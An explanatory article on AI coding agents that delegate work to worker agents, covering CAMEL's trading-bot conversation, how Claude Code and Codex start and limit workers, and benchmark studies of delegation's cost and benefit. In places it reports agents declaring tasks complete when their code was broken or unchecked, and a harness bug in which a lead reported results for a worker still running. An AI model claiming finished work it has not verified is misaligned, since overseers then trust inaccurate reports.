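# Delegating software development from one AI agent to another, and the reliability risks of delegated code

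## What it means for one coding agent to direct another

In delegated software development, one AI agent writes instructions and another carries them out. A person sets the goal and may check in along the way, but most of the messages pass between the agents. Researchers described a simple version in 2023, and in March 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that most coding products supported it. Reliability matters most where mistakes stay hidden. For example, a trading program can run without an error message and still lose money.

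### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that such a model "cannot act; it can only produce text". To get something done, the model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. A coding agent is a language model that repeats this cycle to read and edit files, run commands and see the results.

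The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and starts other agents. The context is the text available to the model at one moment, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool output. Context has a limited size, and text outside it does not affect the model's next output.

Agents work in a workspace, which consists of a project's files and running environment. The files are usually in a repository, which also stores a history of every change. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with an expected value. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a repository, which other people or agents can review before anyone merges them.

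The lead agent holds the overall goal, gives the instructions and combines the results. The worker, which product manuals often call a "subagent", carries out the instructions. A turn is one instruction and the complete response to it, including all the tool calls.

Coding agents resemble one another in some of these parts and differ widely in others. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, along 12 dimensions. Every agent whose model chose its own next step could read, search, edit and execute code, whether through one general command-line tool or dozens of specialised ones. The agents varied more in how they handled a full context, for which Rombaut counted seven strategies. One agent crashes. Several have a model summarise the older messages, and one of those then checks whether the summary lost anything important.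 Rombaut ran no performance tests, so the comparison describes how the agents are built but does not rank them.

### The stock trader and the programmer

*CAMEL*, an early paper from 2023 by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, shows the arrangement in its simplest form. Two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, worked on a task by conversation. In the main example, the lead played a stock trader who gave instructions, and the worker played a Python programmer who answered them.

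The person supplied the two roles and one line, "Develop a trading bot for the stock market". A separate model call, the task specifier, then made that line more specific. Its prompt included a word limit and an instruction to be creative and imaginative. The resulting task was to build a bot that would monitor social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trade on the result. Li and colleagues added this step because agents need a concrete task and a person without trading expertise may struggle to write one. The main business decision, to trade on the mood of social media posts, therefore came from a model, and the basic set-up did not include a step for the person to confirm it.

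The conversation followed a fixed form. Each message from the trader had a line marked Instruction and a line marked Input, which could be "None". Each reply from the programmer opened with the word Solution and closed by asking for the next request. Li and colleagues write the procedure as a pair of functions. Let M<sub>t</sub> be the record of all instructions and solutions up to step t. The trader U produces the next instruction from that record, and the programmer A produces a solution from the record and the new instruction:

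I<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>), S<sub>t+1</sub> = A(M<sub>t</sub>, I<sub>t+1</sub>)

The new pair then joins the record. Both agents therefore saw the entire conversation at every step, which is no longer the usual arrangement.

The trader first asked the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and stock trading, and the programmer listed five packages with the commands to install them. The trader then asked for the lines that import those packages. When it next asked for access to Twitter's programming interface, the programmer supplied code with placeholders for the secret keys. The programmer then wrote a function that labels a tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and another that averages the labels over a list of tweets. Further instructions covered stock prices, tweet searches and placing orders. When the trader asked for a function that turns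 a sentiment score into a trade, it listed the inputs but gave no thresholds, so the programmer chose to buy with all the available money when the score was above 0.5 and sell when it was below −0.5. In the fourteenth and last instruction, the trader asked for a loop to tie everything together, and the programmer wrote one that repeats every 60 seconds. The trader then sent the agreed marker for a finished task.

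### Standing prompts and the failures behind them

Two chat models do not hold such roles for long by themselves. Li and colleagues saw four recurrent failures:

- Role flipping: the programmer begins to give instructions and the trader follows them.
- Repeated instructions: the programmer restates the instruction and adds nothing.
- Empty replies, which the paper calls "flake replies": the programmer promises to do something and never does it.
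- Endless loops: the two agents thank each other or say goodbye over and over. In some conversations the messages even mentioned the loop, and it continued anyway.

To prevent these problems, each agent had a standing prompt, placed in its context before the conversation began. The programmer's prompt included "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" and required a specific solution, with examples, in every reply. It also required the programmer to decline honestly, with reasons, any instruction it could not carry out, and to keep the conversation moving by ending its replies with a request for the next instruction. The trader's prompt required it to give one instruction at a time, ask no questions, and use the completion marker only once the programmer's answers had solved the task.

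A model may not follow its standing prompt, so Li and colleagues also put rules in the surrounding software. The software ended the conversation if the trader gave no instruction for three rounds, if the programmer gave an instruction, or if either agent ran out of context. It also limited conversations to 40 messages, because the cost of a conversation grows with the square of its length. These rules apply whatever the models write, and they reliably catch stalled conversations, but they can't detect that two agents are actively discussing a program that doesn't work.

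### Whether the bot worked

Neither agent ran any of the code. They had no tools and only exchanged text about a program, so neither was a coding agent by the definition above. The project's documentation, CAMEL-AI's *Society*, includes a script for the same trading-bot task. Its main loop passes each message to the other agent, prints it, and stops at the completion marker or after 50 rounds. The script never saves the programmer's code to a file or executes it. The trader also never asked for a test in any of its fourteen instructions.

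The transcript contains faults that running the code would have exposed. The code that places orders imports a package for the Alpaca trading platform, but that package is not among the five the programmer listed for installation. The programmer also used the name `execute_trade` for two functions. The first takes three inputs and decides whether to buy, sell or hold; the second takes seven and sends the order. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one, so if someone installs the missing package and pastes the fourteen answers into one file in order, the final loop calls the seven-input function with three inputs and stops with an error before its first trade. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, because the error is a conflict between the ninth answer and the eleventh. The trader, who had only the text of the conversation, declared the task complete.

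Li and colleagues evaluated their method on programming, but in a way that could miss such faults. They took 100 tasks from a set of coding conversations, had GPT-4 condense each conversation into one solution, and had GPT-4 compare it with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 preferred the two-agent solution in 76% of cases. Humans judged only non-programming tasks, because code is hard to assess without running it. The 76% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that conversation produced fuller answers, but weak evidence that the programs worked.

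### What has changed since

Models now have the tools that the stock trader and the programmer lacked, and they can work for much longer. The usual measure of this is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

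A 50% success rate is far too low for software that handles money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability because the measurement would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort it. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged holistically than when it is scored automatically. The 27-hour figure is therefore much more useful for deciding how large a job a lead can sensibly hand over than for deciding whether the result is fit to use unchecked.

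### Starting a worker

In current products, one agent delegates to another by calling it as a tool. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all use the same loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, and that some of the tools are other agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the steps in detail.

The lead first picks a type of worker by comparing the task with each type's short description of the jobs it suits. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code can do this without being asked. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, starts workers only when someone explicitly asks for them, according to its manual, *Subagents*, as of June 2026.

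The lead then calls the tool with a message describing the task, and the harness opens a fresh context for the worker. In Claude Code, that context normally holds the worker's own standing prompt, the lead's message, the project's written instruction files and a summary of the repository's state. Two built-in worker types, for exploring code and for planning, skip the instruction files and the summary to save time and money. Unlike CAMEL's programmer, which could look back at every earlier message, a worker in Claude Code usually can't see the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. A rule that the person mentioned an hour earlier therefore reaches the worker only if the lead repeats it or someone has written it into the project's files.

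Next the worker reads and edits files and runs commands. By default it starts in the lead's current directory and changes the same files. The person or the lead can instead give it a separate working copy of the repository to keep its edits apart. By default that copy branches from the project's main line, not the lead's current position, so it may lack the lead's latest changes. The worker has no tool for asking the person questions, so if the message is ambiguous, it has to guess or raise the matter with the lead.

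When the worker finishes, only its report enters the lead's context. Search results, logs and failed attempts stay in the worker's context. This is a large part of the appeal of delegating, because a test run can produce thousands of lines when the lead needs only three. It also means the lead receives a description of the work instead of the work itself.

Even this last hand-off depends on careful engineering in the harness. Before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, a worker cut off by a server error could return the error text as its findings. Until version 2.1.211, the lead sometimes reported results for a background worker that was still running. Anthropic fixed both faults in the harness, and better instructions would not have helped.

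Several workers can run at once. In an OpenAI example for programmers, a root agent uses three workers to review a pull request, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, then reconciles their findings into a single list.

Other harnesses divide control differently. Rombaut found explicit delegation in five of the 13 agents, each with a different mechanism. The open-source version of Codex gives the model separate tools to start a worker, send it further input, resume it, wait for it and close it. OpenCode lets the model choose among specialists whose permissions the harness fixes in advance. OpenHands records each delegation in the same replayable event log as every other action. Gemini CLI gives each worker a deadline and, when time runs out, one final turn to return what it has.

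### Limits on what a worker can do

Agents that can start other agents could multiply without limit, so harnesses cap the depth of delegation. Claude Code allows five levels below the main conversation, and agents on the fifth level do not receive the tool for starting others. Codex allows one level by default and six open agents at a time. OpenAI advises against raising the depth without a specific need, because a broadly worded instruction can then lead agents at every level to start more agents, which adds cost and delay.

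Whoever defines a worker in Claude Code can also limit its tools, by listing either those it may use or those it may not. The built-in exploring worker, for example, cannot write or edit files. But a worker without editing tools can still change files if it has the command line, since ordinary commands can write to disk. Anthropic's example of a worker that should only read a database therefore adds a script that checks each command before it runs and blocks any that would alter data. Codex can run a worker in a read-only sandbox, where the harness applies the restriction to the commands themselves.

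### Resuming a worker or starting a new one

After the first report, the lead often needs further work, such as a correction, a missing case, or a related task. It can message the same worker again or start a new one.

In Claude Code, a resumed worker keeps its earlier conversation, including its tool calls, their results and its reasoning, and continues from where it stopped. The lead can therefore write "now do the same for sell orders" and expect the worker to understand. The worker also keeps any misunderstanding it formed the first time. On a long job, its memory may be less complete than it appears, because the harness summarises a worker's older messages when the context fills up, as it does for the lead. The built-in exploring and planning workers cannot be resumed, because they end after one job.

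A new worker starts with a fresh context, so it has to read the code for itself, and the lead has to explain the task again, including any decisions made since the first message. But the new worker doesn't inherit the first worker's assumptions, which is useful when its job is to check those assumptions.

Claude Code offers a third option, the fork, which copies the lead's whole conversation into the worker. The lead does not have to explain the background to a fork, so forks suit side tasks that depend on a long discussion. But a fork inherits any mistakes in that discussion, which makes it a poor choice for an independent review of the lead's plan.

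## Deciding whether a second agent is worth its cost

Delegating a job nearly always uses more computing than giving it to one agent, because each agent has to read the project for itself. In the most detailed test of whether the extra computing produces a better program, Lyu, Yin and Zhang had Codex build the same programs alone and with permission to delegate, and scored the work every five minutes (*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, November 2026).

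### Two benchmarks

Lyu and colleagues took their tasks from two existing benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), usually shortened to NL2Repo, the agent starts with an empty workspace and a long written specification of a Python library. The original library's tests, which the agent never sees, score the result.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a finished program and its documentation. The agent may run the program on any input but may not look inside it, and must write new source code that behaves identically. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Hidden tests run the new program and compare its output with the original's.

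An agent can settle almost any question about correct behaviour by running the finished program, or reference program. For example, it can see what the original prints for an empty file. On NL2Repo, the agent can only reread the specification. Some real projects have a reference program, such as a bank's replacement for an old interest calculator, but most are closer to NL2Repo, such as a firm's first trading bot.

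Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. When NL2Repo appeared in December 2025, the best agents passed about 40% of the tests on average, and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5. The scores below also show the average share of hidden tests passed. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure is useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can come from a fundamental flaw. Almost none of the runs on hard programs passed every test, so a high score here does not mean a program is ready to use.

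### A small gain for about three times the cost

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ten at each of three difficulty levels. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on both and repeated the ProgramBench comparison with the later GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. One extra sentence in the prompt allowed the lead agent to delegate independent parts "when useful" and to decide how many workers to start. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated every time it was allowed to, typically to 7 to 10 workers. A run ended when the agent declared the program complete, or after four hours.

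| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, lead with workers | Cost, one agent | Cost, lead with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Costs are averages per run, calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices so that the generations are comparable. Adding workers raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. More than half of the largest gain came from one program, hush, on which the single agent scored 13% and the lead scored 88%. The model with the largest gain had a median gain of 1.5 points.

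Using workers looks even worse when both setups have the same budget. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6% of the tests, while the lead passed none because it had no working program yet. The single agent stayed ahead at every budget up to about $23, four times the average cost of a single run.

On NL2Repo, delegating cost more but was faster. The lead had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent, and finished in 19 minutes instead of 27. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so a module can score as soon as a worker finishes it. ProgramBench tests only the whole program, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes on it with or without workers.

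Running the workers on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, did not help. The final program scored about two points below the single Sol agent's on both benchmarks and still cost more to produce. On NL2Repo, the Luna workers accounted for only 3% of the total cost. The rest came from the lead, which alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent.

Two runs of the same setup on the same task usually differed by about 7 points, which is more than any of the average gains. On 10 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks, workers helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but the 95% confidence interval for the NL2Repo gain still runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. The cost multiple is more certain, with an interval of 3.3 to 4.5. Someone who tries each setup once on their own project will therefore learn roughly what delegation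 costs, but almost nothing about whether it helps.

On ProgramBench, the gain was larger on hard programs. The median gain on the ten hard tasks was 2.0, 5.6 and 8.4 points for the three generations in order, while the median gain on the easier tasks never exceeded 1.7 points. NL2Repo did not show this pattern.

Lyu and colleagues also ran a smaller replication on Claude Code with Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, using ten random tasks from each benchmark and one run per setup. On ProgramBench, the lead scored 95.5%, against 90.7% for the single agent, but cost 3.1 times as much. Essentially all the gain came from three hard programs, on which workers added 13 to 19 points. On NL2Repo, the lead scored lower, 90.5% against 94.4%, because it left out helper code that the tests needed in one task, while the two setups were level on the other nine.

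### Where other studies agree and differ

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with and without delegation on 354 tasks. Delegation used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. On small bug fixes in existing projects, it cut the share of tasks solved from 83% to 59% for Claude Code and from 77% to 59% for Kimi Code, while Codex stayed at 71%. On four benchmarks of larger jobs, delegation's average effect on tests passed rose with program size, from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4.

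In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness they built. A longer prompt telling a single agent to plan, implement and verify raised its score from 52.1% to 57.7%. The best teams reached about 63%, at three to seven times the cost.

Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they found the largest gains on easy tasks. This may be because their single agent, which ran on a lower reasoning setting, stopped after about two minutes, compared with 39 minutes in Lyu and colleagues' runs. An agent that stops so soon probably leaves simple features unfinished, so almost any extra work would raise its score.

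### Checks that a single agent skips

Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of ProgramBench's 18 hard tasks to find out where the gain on hard programs comes from. They read 17 of the single agent's GPT-5.6 Sol runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. The checks were often too narrow. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program against a database it could reach. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, it compared its program with the original after merging normal output and error messages into one stream. It therefore missed that its program sent error messages to the wrong stream, which caused at least 56 hidden tests to fail in each run.

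The workers did much of the checking that had been missing. On four hard tasks, including skeema and gittype, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead agent started 7 to 20 workers per run. They ran the reference program and reported what it did, and the lead wrote all the code in the final program.

If checking explains the gain, a single agent that checks more should get much of it without delegating. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding a short instruction, the probe sentence, to the prompt. It told the agent to try every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing any code, record the exact results, and check each recorded behaviour before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence raised the score by an average of 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while permission to delegate raised the score by an average of 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gains were smaller,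 at 1.3 points for the probe sentence and 4.9 for delegation, because a few tasks account for much of both averages.

### The price of a point on atlas

The probe sentence had its largest effect on atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases.

| Setup on atlas | Hidden tests passed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47.4% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, with the probe sentence | 75.0% | $3.80 |
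| GPT-5.6 Sol with workers | 76.8% | $31.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88.2% | $4.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with workers | 90.5% | $11.70 |

Samway and colleagues measure the efficiency of a setup as the points it gains over a single agent, divided by the money it adds:

efficiency = (score of the setup − score of one agent) / (cost of the setup − cost of one agent)

The probe sentence adds 27.6 points for $1.60, or about 17 points per dollar. Workers add 29.4 points for $28.80, or about one point per dollar. For someone who has already tried the probe sentence, workers would add 1.8 points for another $27.20, or about $15 per point, and that gain is well within the normal variation between runs. The newer model alone scored higher than either and cost much less than the workers.

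Atlas is an extreme case. Across the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's workers added 1.2 points for $12.63, or about $10.50 per point. That is a small sum for one important program, but the gain is unreliable, and the same money would pay for two more complete attempts by a single agent.

### Whether newer models still need workers

On the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from delegation fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The gain from the probe sentence fell from 6.7 to 0.8 and then to −1.5. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer single agents already check more, so workers and reminders have less to add. This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked alone for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't fit GPT-6 Sol, which stopped after 19 minutes and ran about half as many differential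 tests as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The decline was also uneven across tasks. Most of it came from six tasks outside the random sample, including atlas. The average gain on those six fell from 15.0 points with the oldest model to 2.9 with the newest. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose between the same two models. The 2.8-point average also includes a 28-point loss on quinn, a networking library, where one worker's module made every client call wait 30 seconds. Workers therefore helped the newest model less on some hard programs, but not on all of them.

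The probe sentence does not always help. With the same model in DeepSeek's harness, dsh, it did not raise the average score on four tasks where it had added 12 to 28 points in Codex. NL2Repo has no reference program, so for four of its hard tasks Lyu and colleagues instead told the agent to check every example in the specification. On each task, every run with that instruction scored lower than every run without it.

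Sometimes it is enough to let the same agent work longer. Opus 5.5 stopped work on the program atlas after an hour at 81.7%, but reached 91.1% when Lyu and colleagues continued the run to four hours. A weaker model, MiniMax-M3, did not improve when its run on another program was continued in the same way, and it marked the task finished ten times in a row.

### Restarting with an empty conversation

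To test whether early stopping explained the gap between agents, Lyu and colleagues extended the runs on three hard programs: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the blockchain language Solidity. Whenever the agent stopped, it received a message with the remaining time and an instruction to continue. The single agent had up to 20 hours, and the lead usually had four.

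The single agent's progress slowed after several hours. To test whether its long conversation was slowing it down, Lyu and colleagues took its code after 8 to 12 hours and had two agents continue from it separately. One resumed the old conversation, and the other started with an empty one and had its context cleared every three hours.

The agent with a fresh context was ahead after an hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models. Its lead was usually less than a point, and the final scores were close in five of the six.

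The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent's notes listed one unfinished item, the colouring of program code. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program were about colouring, but only one of the 173 failing tests involved it. The agent's score did not change. Two fresh agents read the manual and compared 37 and 22 features, while the resumed agent compared 6. They passed 19 and 48 more tests within the hour. When each approach had cost $153 in total, the fresh agents scored 91.7% and 89.3%, a lead agent with workers that had started from nothing scored 90.1%, and the resumed agent, which had kept its conversation, scored 82.5%.

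Here, restarting a single agent helped about as much as adding workers would have for the same money. This is plausible because each worker also starts with an empty conversation. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, however, both restarted and resumed agents stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points behind the lead agent with workers at equal cost.

### Code in modules

Lyu and colleagues point to the structure of the code to explain that remaining gap. On delta, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The lead had instructions in the extended runs to give each worker its own module, and it ended up with 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. The single agent's run ended at $260 with a score of 75.2%. At the same cost, the lead scored 84.0%, and it eventually reached 91.5% at a total cost of $1,201.

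This evidence is weaker than the evidence for checking, because Lyu and colleagues observed the difference in structure but did not test it separately. In shorter runs on delta, they gave a single agent the same instruction to split the work into modules, and the instruction accounted for at most 3.5 points of a 13.8-point advantage. On lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote one file when working alone and still finished level with the lead.

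Splitting the work can also do harm. On solar, the lead ended at 46.0% after spending $73, while the single agent reached 66.4% for $128 and was also ahead at equal cost. Part of the loss came from a check the lead added to code that every input passes through. The check rejected any text string followed by a line break, and every import line in Solidity has one. The lead then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all passed. Two repeat runs also ended below the single agent, but most of their shortfall was on tests they had never passed, so this mistake explains only part of the result. With Opus 5.5 on Claude Code, however, workers raised the solar score from 81.3% to 91.5%.

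Another loss came from a missing connection between modules. In a rebuild of the programming language Lua, the lead wrote the core and gave each standard library to a worker. Two of the libraries needed information from inside the core, and no agent had the job of providing it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

### When to add a worker

For most jobs, the cheapest sensible order is:

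1. Start with one agent on the strongest model available. For a small fix in an existing project, stay with one agent.
2. If an older version of the program exists, tell the agent to explore it before writing code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.
3. When the agent says it has finished, look at what its checks covered. If a trading program has never received a rejected order in a test, name that gap and tell the agent to continue.
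4. If the agent keeps returning to one feature while others still fail, start a fresh session on the same code.

Workers are worth trying when a large program still has many failing features after a restart, especially if the single agent has put nearly everything in one file. They are also worth trying when time is short. In six pairs of Claude Code runs on delta and solar, Opus 5.5 with workers reached about the same average score in two hours as the single agent did in four.

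The work also has to divide into largely independent parts. If most features depend on the same central code, one agent should own that code and test the whole program with new inputs after every change to it. Before delegating routinely, it is worth running both the one-agent and two-agent setups several times on past jobs, with a budget of about four times the cost of a single run.

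## Dividing the work between the agents

Once a lead has decided to delegate, it has to divide the work. A worker has only the lead's message and the files in the workspace to work from. If the lead divides the work badly, a worker may lack something it needs, or edit code that another agent is changing at the same time.

### What makes a good subtask

A subtask should be small enough for one worker to finish in one session. It should produce something the lead can check, such as a function that passes a given test. The lead should order the subtasks by dependency, so that no worker has to build on code that doesn't exist yet. Only one agent should be allowed to edit any given file.

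Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, gives a small example, a web application called Link Shelf that stores bookmarks. The lead divides it among three workers:

- The data worker writes `db.js`, which saves and retrieves bookmarks, and a short report on how to use it.
- The validation worker writes `validation.js`, which holds the rules for acceptable input, and a similar report.
- The routes worker reads both reports and then writes `server.js`, which answers web requests with the help of the other two files.

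The data and validation workers can run at the same time. The routes worker has to wait because it needs the names and inputs of functions that the others are still writing. Claude Code has an experimental feature that enforces this kind of order. It keeps a shared task list and automatically unblocks each task when the tasks it depends on are finished.

The lead can shorten the wait by defining the interfaces first. An interface is the set of names, inputs and outputs through which one part of a program uses another. For a trading bot, the lead might decide that the order function takes a stock, a quantity and a price limit, and returns either an order number or a reason for rejection. One worker can then write that function while another writes the strategy that calls it. No agent made this decision for CAMEL's trading bot, and the programmer wrote two functions called `execute_trade` that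 took different inputs.

Osmani also says that three focused agents consistently outperform one agent working three times as long. The talk includes no measurements to support this, and Lyu and colleagues found the opposite on most budgets when costs were equal.

### The CodeDelegator protocol

Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeDelegator*, turned the rules about size and checkable results into a fixed protocol. The lead plans and assesses but never writes or runs code. Each worker handles one subtask in a fresh context, and the harness discards the worker afterwards. This keeps error messages and failed attempts out of the context in which the lead plans the next step. The protocol has five steps:

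1. The lead divides the job into a sequence of subtasks, each with a clear expected outcome.
2. For the next subtask, the lead writes a specification with three parts, σ = (D, I, R). The directive D states the goal and constraints in ordinary language. The inputs I point to existing data and give its type, size and some sample values. The return schema R lists the name and type of each output and the conditions it must meet.
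3. A new worker receives the specification and access to the inputs. It writes code, runs it, reads any errors and revises, for up to 20 rounds in the experiments.
4. The worker returns a structured result, ρ = (S, A, M, E): a status of success or failure, the outputs, a short summary and, after a failure, a brief explanation of the cause.
5. The lead chooses what to do next. It can proceed, which stores the outputs and moves to the next subtask. It can retry with a new worker and a clearer specification, if the old one was ambiguous or left something out. Or it can replan, which changes the division itself, if the subtask was badly chosen or the retries have run out.

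Fei and colleagues illustrate the messages with a job that analyses competitors' prices. The inputs to one subtask are a table of 847 rows and a list of exchange rates. The directive is to remove rows with a repeated product number, fill each missing price with the last price above it, drop rows without a product number and convert everything to US dollars. The return schema requires a table in dollars with no empty prices or product numbers. The worker reports success and returns 821 rows.

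The table meets every condition in the schema but can still be wrong. Once the duplicates are gone, the row above a missing price belongs to a different product, so the gap is filled with that product's price. If the two rows are in different currencies, the conversion also applies the wrong exchange rate. The lead would probably proceed, since it has a status of success, a table of the right form and a one-line summary. To catch the error, the return schema would need a condition on meaning as well as form, such as requiring every price to come from a record of the same product.

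Fei and colleagues tested the protocol on customer-service and tool-use tasks, not on building programs. On MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks involving files, websites, databases and online services, it succeeded on 38.4%, compared with 26.4% for a single agent that also acted by writing code. Replacing the structured messages and separate workspaces with ordinary written messages lowered the success rate by 4.7 points. Also merging the lead and workers into one agent lowered it by 10.5 points in total.

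The protocol also succeeded more consistently on simulated airline bookings. With DeepSeek V3.2, it completed 46% of the tasks in all four attempts, compared with 32% for the single code-writing agent. It did worse on database tasks, completing 41.7%, compared with 52.4% for an agent that made one tool call at a time. Fei and colleagues attribute this to loops of database commands that fail halfway and leave the records inconsistent. The same fault in a payment system could debit one account without crediting another.

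The protocol runs its subtasks one after another, so these results are no guide to how well it would coordinate workers in parallel.

### Delegating planning, coding or checking

The ProgramBench runs that Samway and colleagues published in October 2026 are also the most systematic comparison of ways to divide a programming job. Depending on the setup, the lead agent was prompted to use workers only for planning, only for implementation, only for verification, or for all three. In the planning-only setup, workers ran the reference program and reported how it behaved, and the lead then wrote and checked all the code. Verification workers tested the lead's program but could not change it.

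Their efficiency measure, η, is the ratio from the atlas example, expressed as points gained per extra $100 spent across the whole benchmark. A single agent prompted to plan, implement and verify by itself scored 57.7% at $0.38 per task, while planning workers scored 63.4% at $1.12 per task. Over 200 tasks, that is a gain of 5.7 points for about $148 more, so η is about 3.8.

The table shows the setups in which the lead waited for its workers. In the last two columns, the workers are the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Sol, while Sol remains the lead.

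| Work given to workers | Score, Sol workers | Cost per task | η | Score, Luna workers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 63.4% | $1.12 | 3.8 | 60.1% | $0.40 |
| Implementation | 59.6% | $0.78 | 2.4 | 56.4% | $0.43 |
| Verification | 60.0% | $1.07 | 1.7 | 58.7% | $0.44 |
| All three | 63.1% | $2.29 | 1.4 | 56.9% | $0.52 |

Delegating only the planning gave the same score as delegating everything, at half the cost. This makes sense for ProgramBench, where an agent has to discover what a program does before writing it, and several workers can explore different features at once. The result for verification is less clear because the leads did not follow the prompt exactly. They made 55% of their verification calls while the team was still editing code.

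Cheap workers helped with planning but made the program worse when they wrote code for it. The lead can use the facts a planning worker gives it, but it has to fit an implementation worker's code into the program. This may explain why cheap Luna workers did not help in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where the lead could give them any job.

Samway and colleagues report an η of 51 for Luna planners, 13 times the figure for Sol planners. Because the Luna planners added only about two cents per task, a tiny change in cost would change that η greatly. When the lead kept working alongside its Luna planners, they gained 2.8 points for 12 cents per task, which gives an η of about 12, still much better than the figure for Sol planners.

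Cheap workers did not make up for a weak lead. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, scored 51.6% as the lead of Luna planners, well below the score of a single Sol agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored no higher than it did alone. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated, but it gained 4 to 6 points when the prompt told it to use workers at every stage.

### Team size and waiting

Samway and colleagues then fixed the team size at 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers under a Sol lead. Planning teams kept improving as they grew, scoring 2.2 points higher with 16 workers than with 2. Implementation and verification teams improved up to 4 workers and then levelled off.

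The reason seems to be that each extra planner brought new information. Each planner ran the reference program about seven times regardless of team size, so the total rose from 15 runs to 109. Adding implementation workers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces. With 16 workers, each assignment shrank to under a third of its former length, and the cheap model made 85% of the edits instead of 54%. In its final check, the lead ran the reference program five or six times, whether it was combining code from 2 workers or 16.

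Sixteen Luna planners scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost, but that team delegated every stage. The saving was closer to 40% when compared with Sol workers that only planned.

The lead can wait for its workers or continue its own work while they run. A lead that waits can still start several workers at once. With a short prompt that left delegation mostly to the lead, waiting took 6.5 minutes per task and scored 61.8%, while working in parallel took 2.6 minutes and scored 55.9%. Some of the parallel leads acted on partial results or ended the task before their workers had finished. With a longer prompt that told the lead to collect every report before moving on, the difference in score disappeared, and parallel work was still faster, at 7.6 minutes compared with 9.5.

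Letting agents message one another during the work did not raise the score. Workers sent most of their messages to the lead, which would receive their final reports anyway. Teams of only Luna agents lost 7.1 points, and the harness rejected about half of their workers' messages, mostly because the workers had addressed them incorrectly.

### When the plan already exists

The advantage of planning workers disappeared on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python libraries. Each task supplies the file layout, an empty version of every function and the full set of tests. The agent only has to fill in the functions, so it has little left to discover. On this benchmark, implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten setups.

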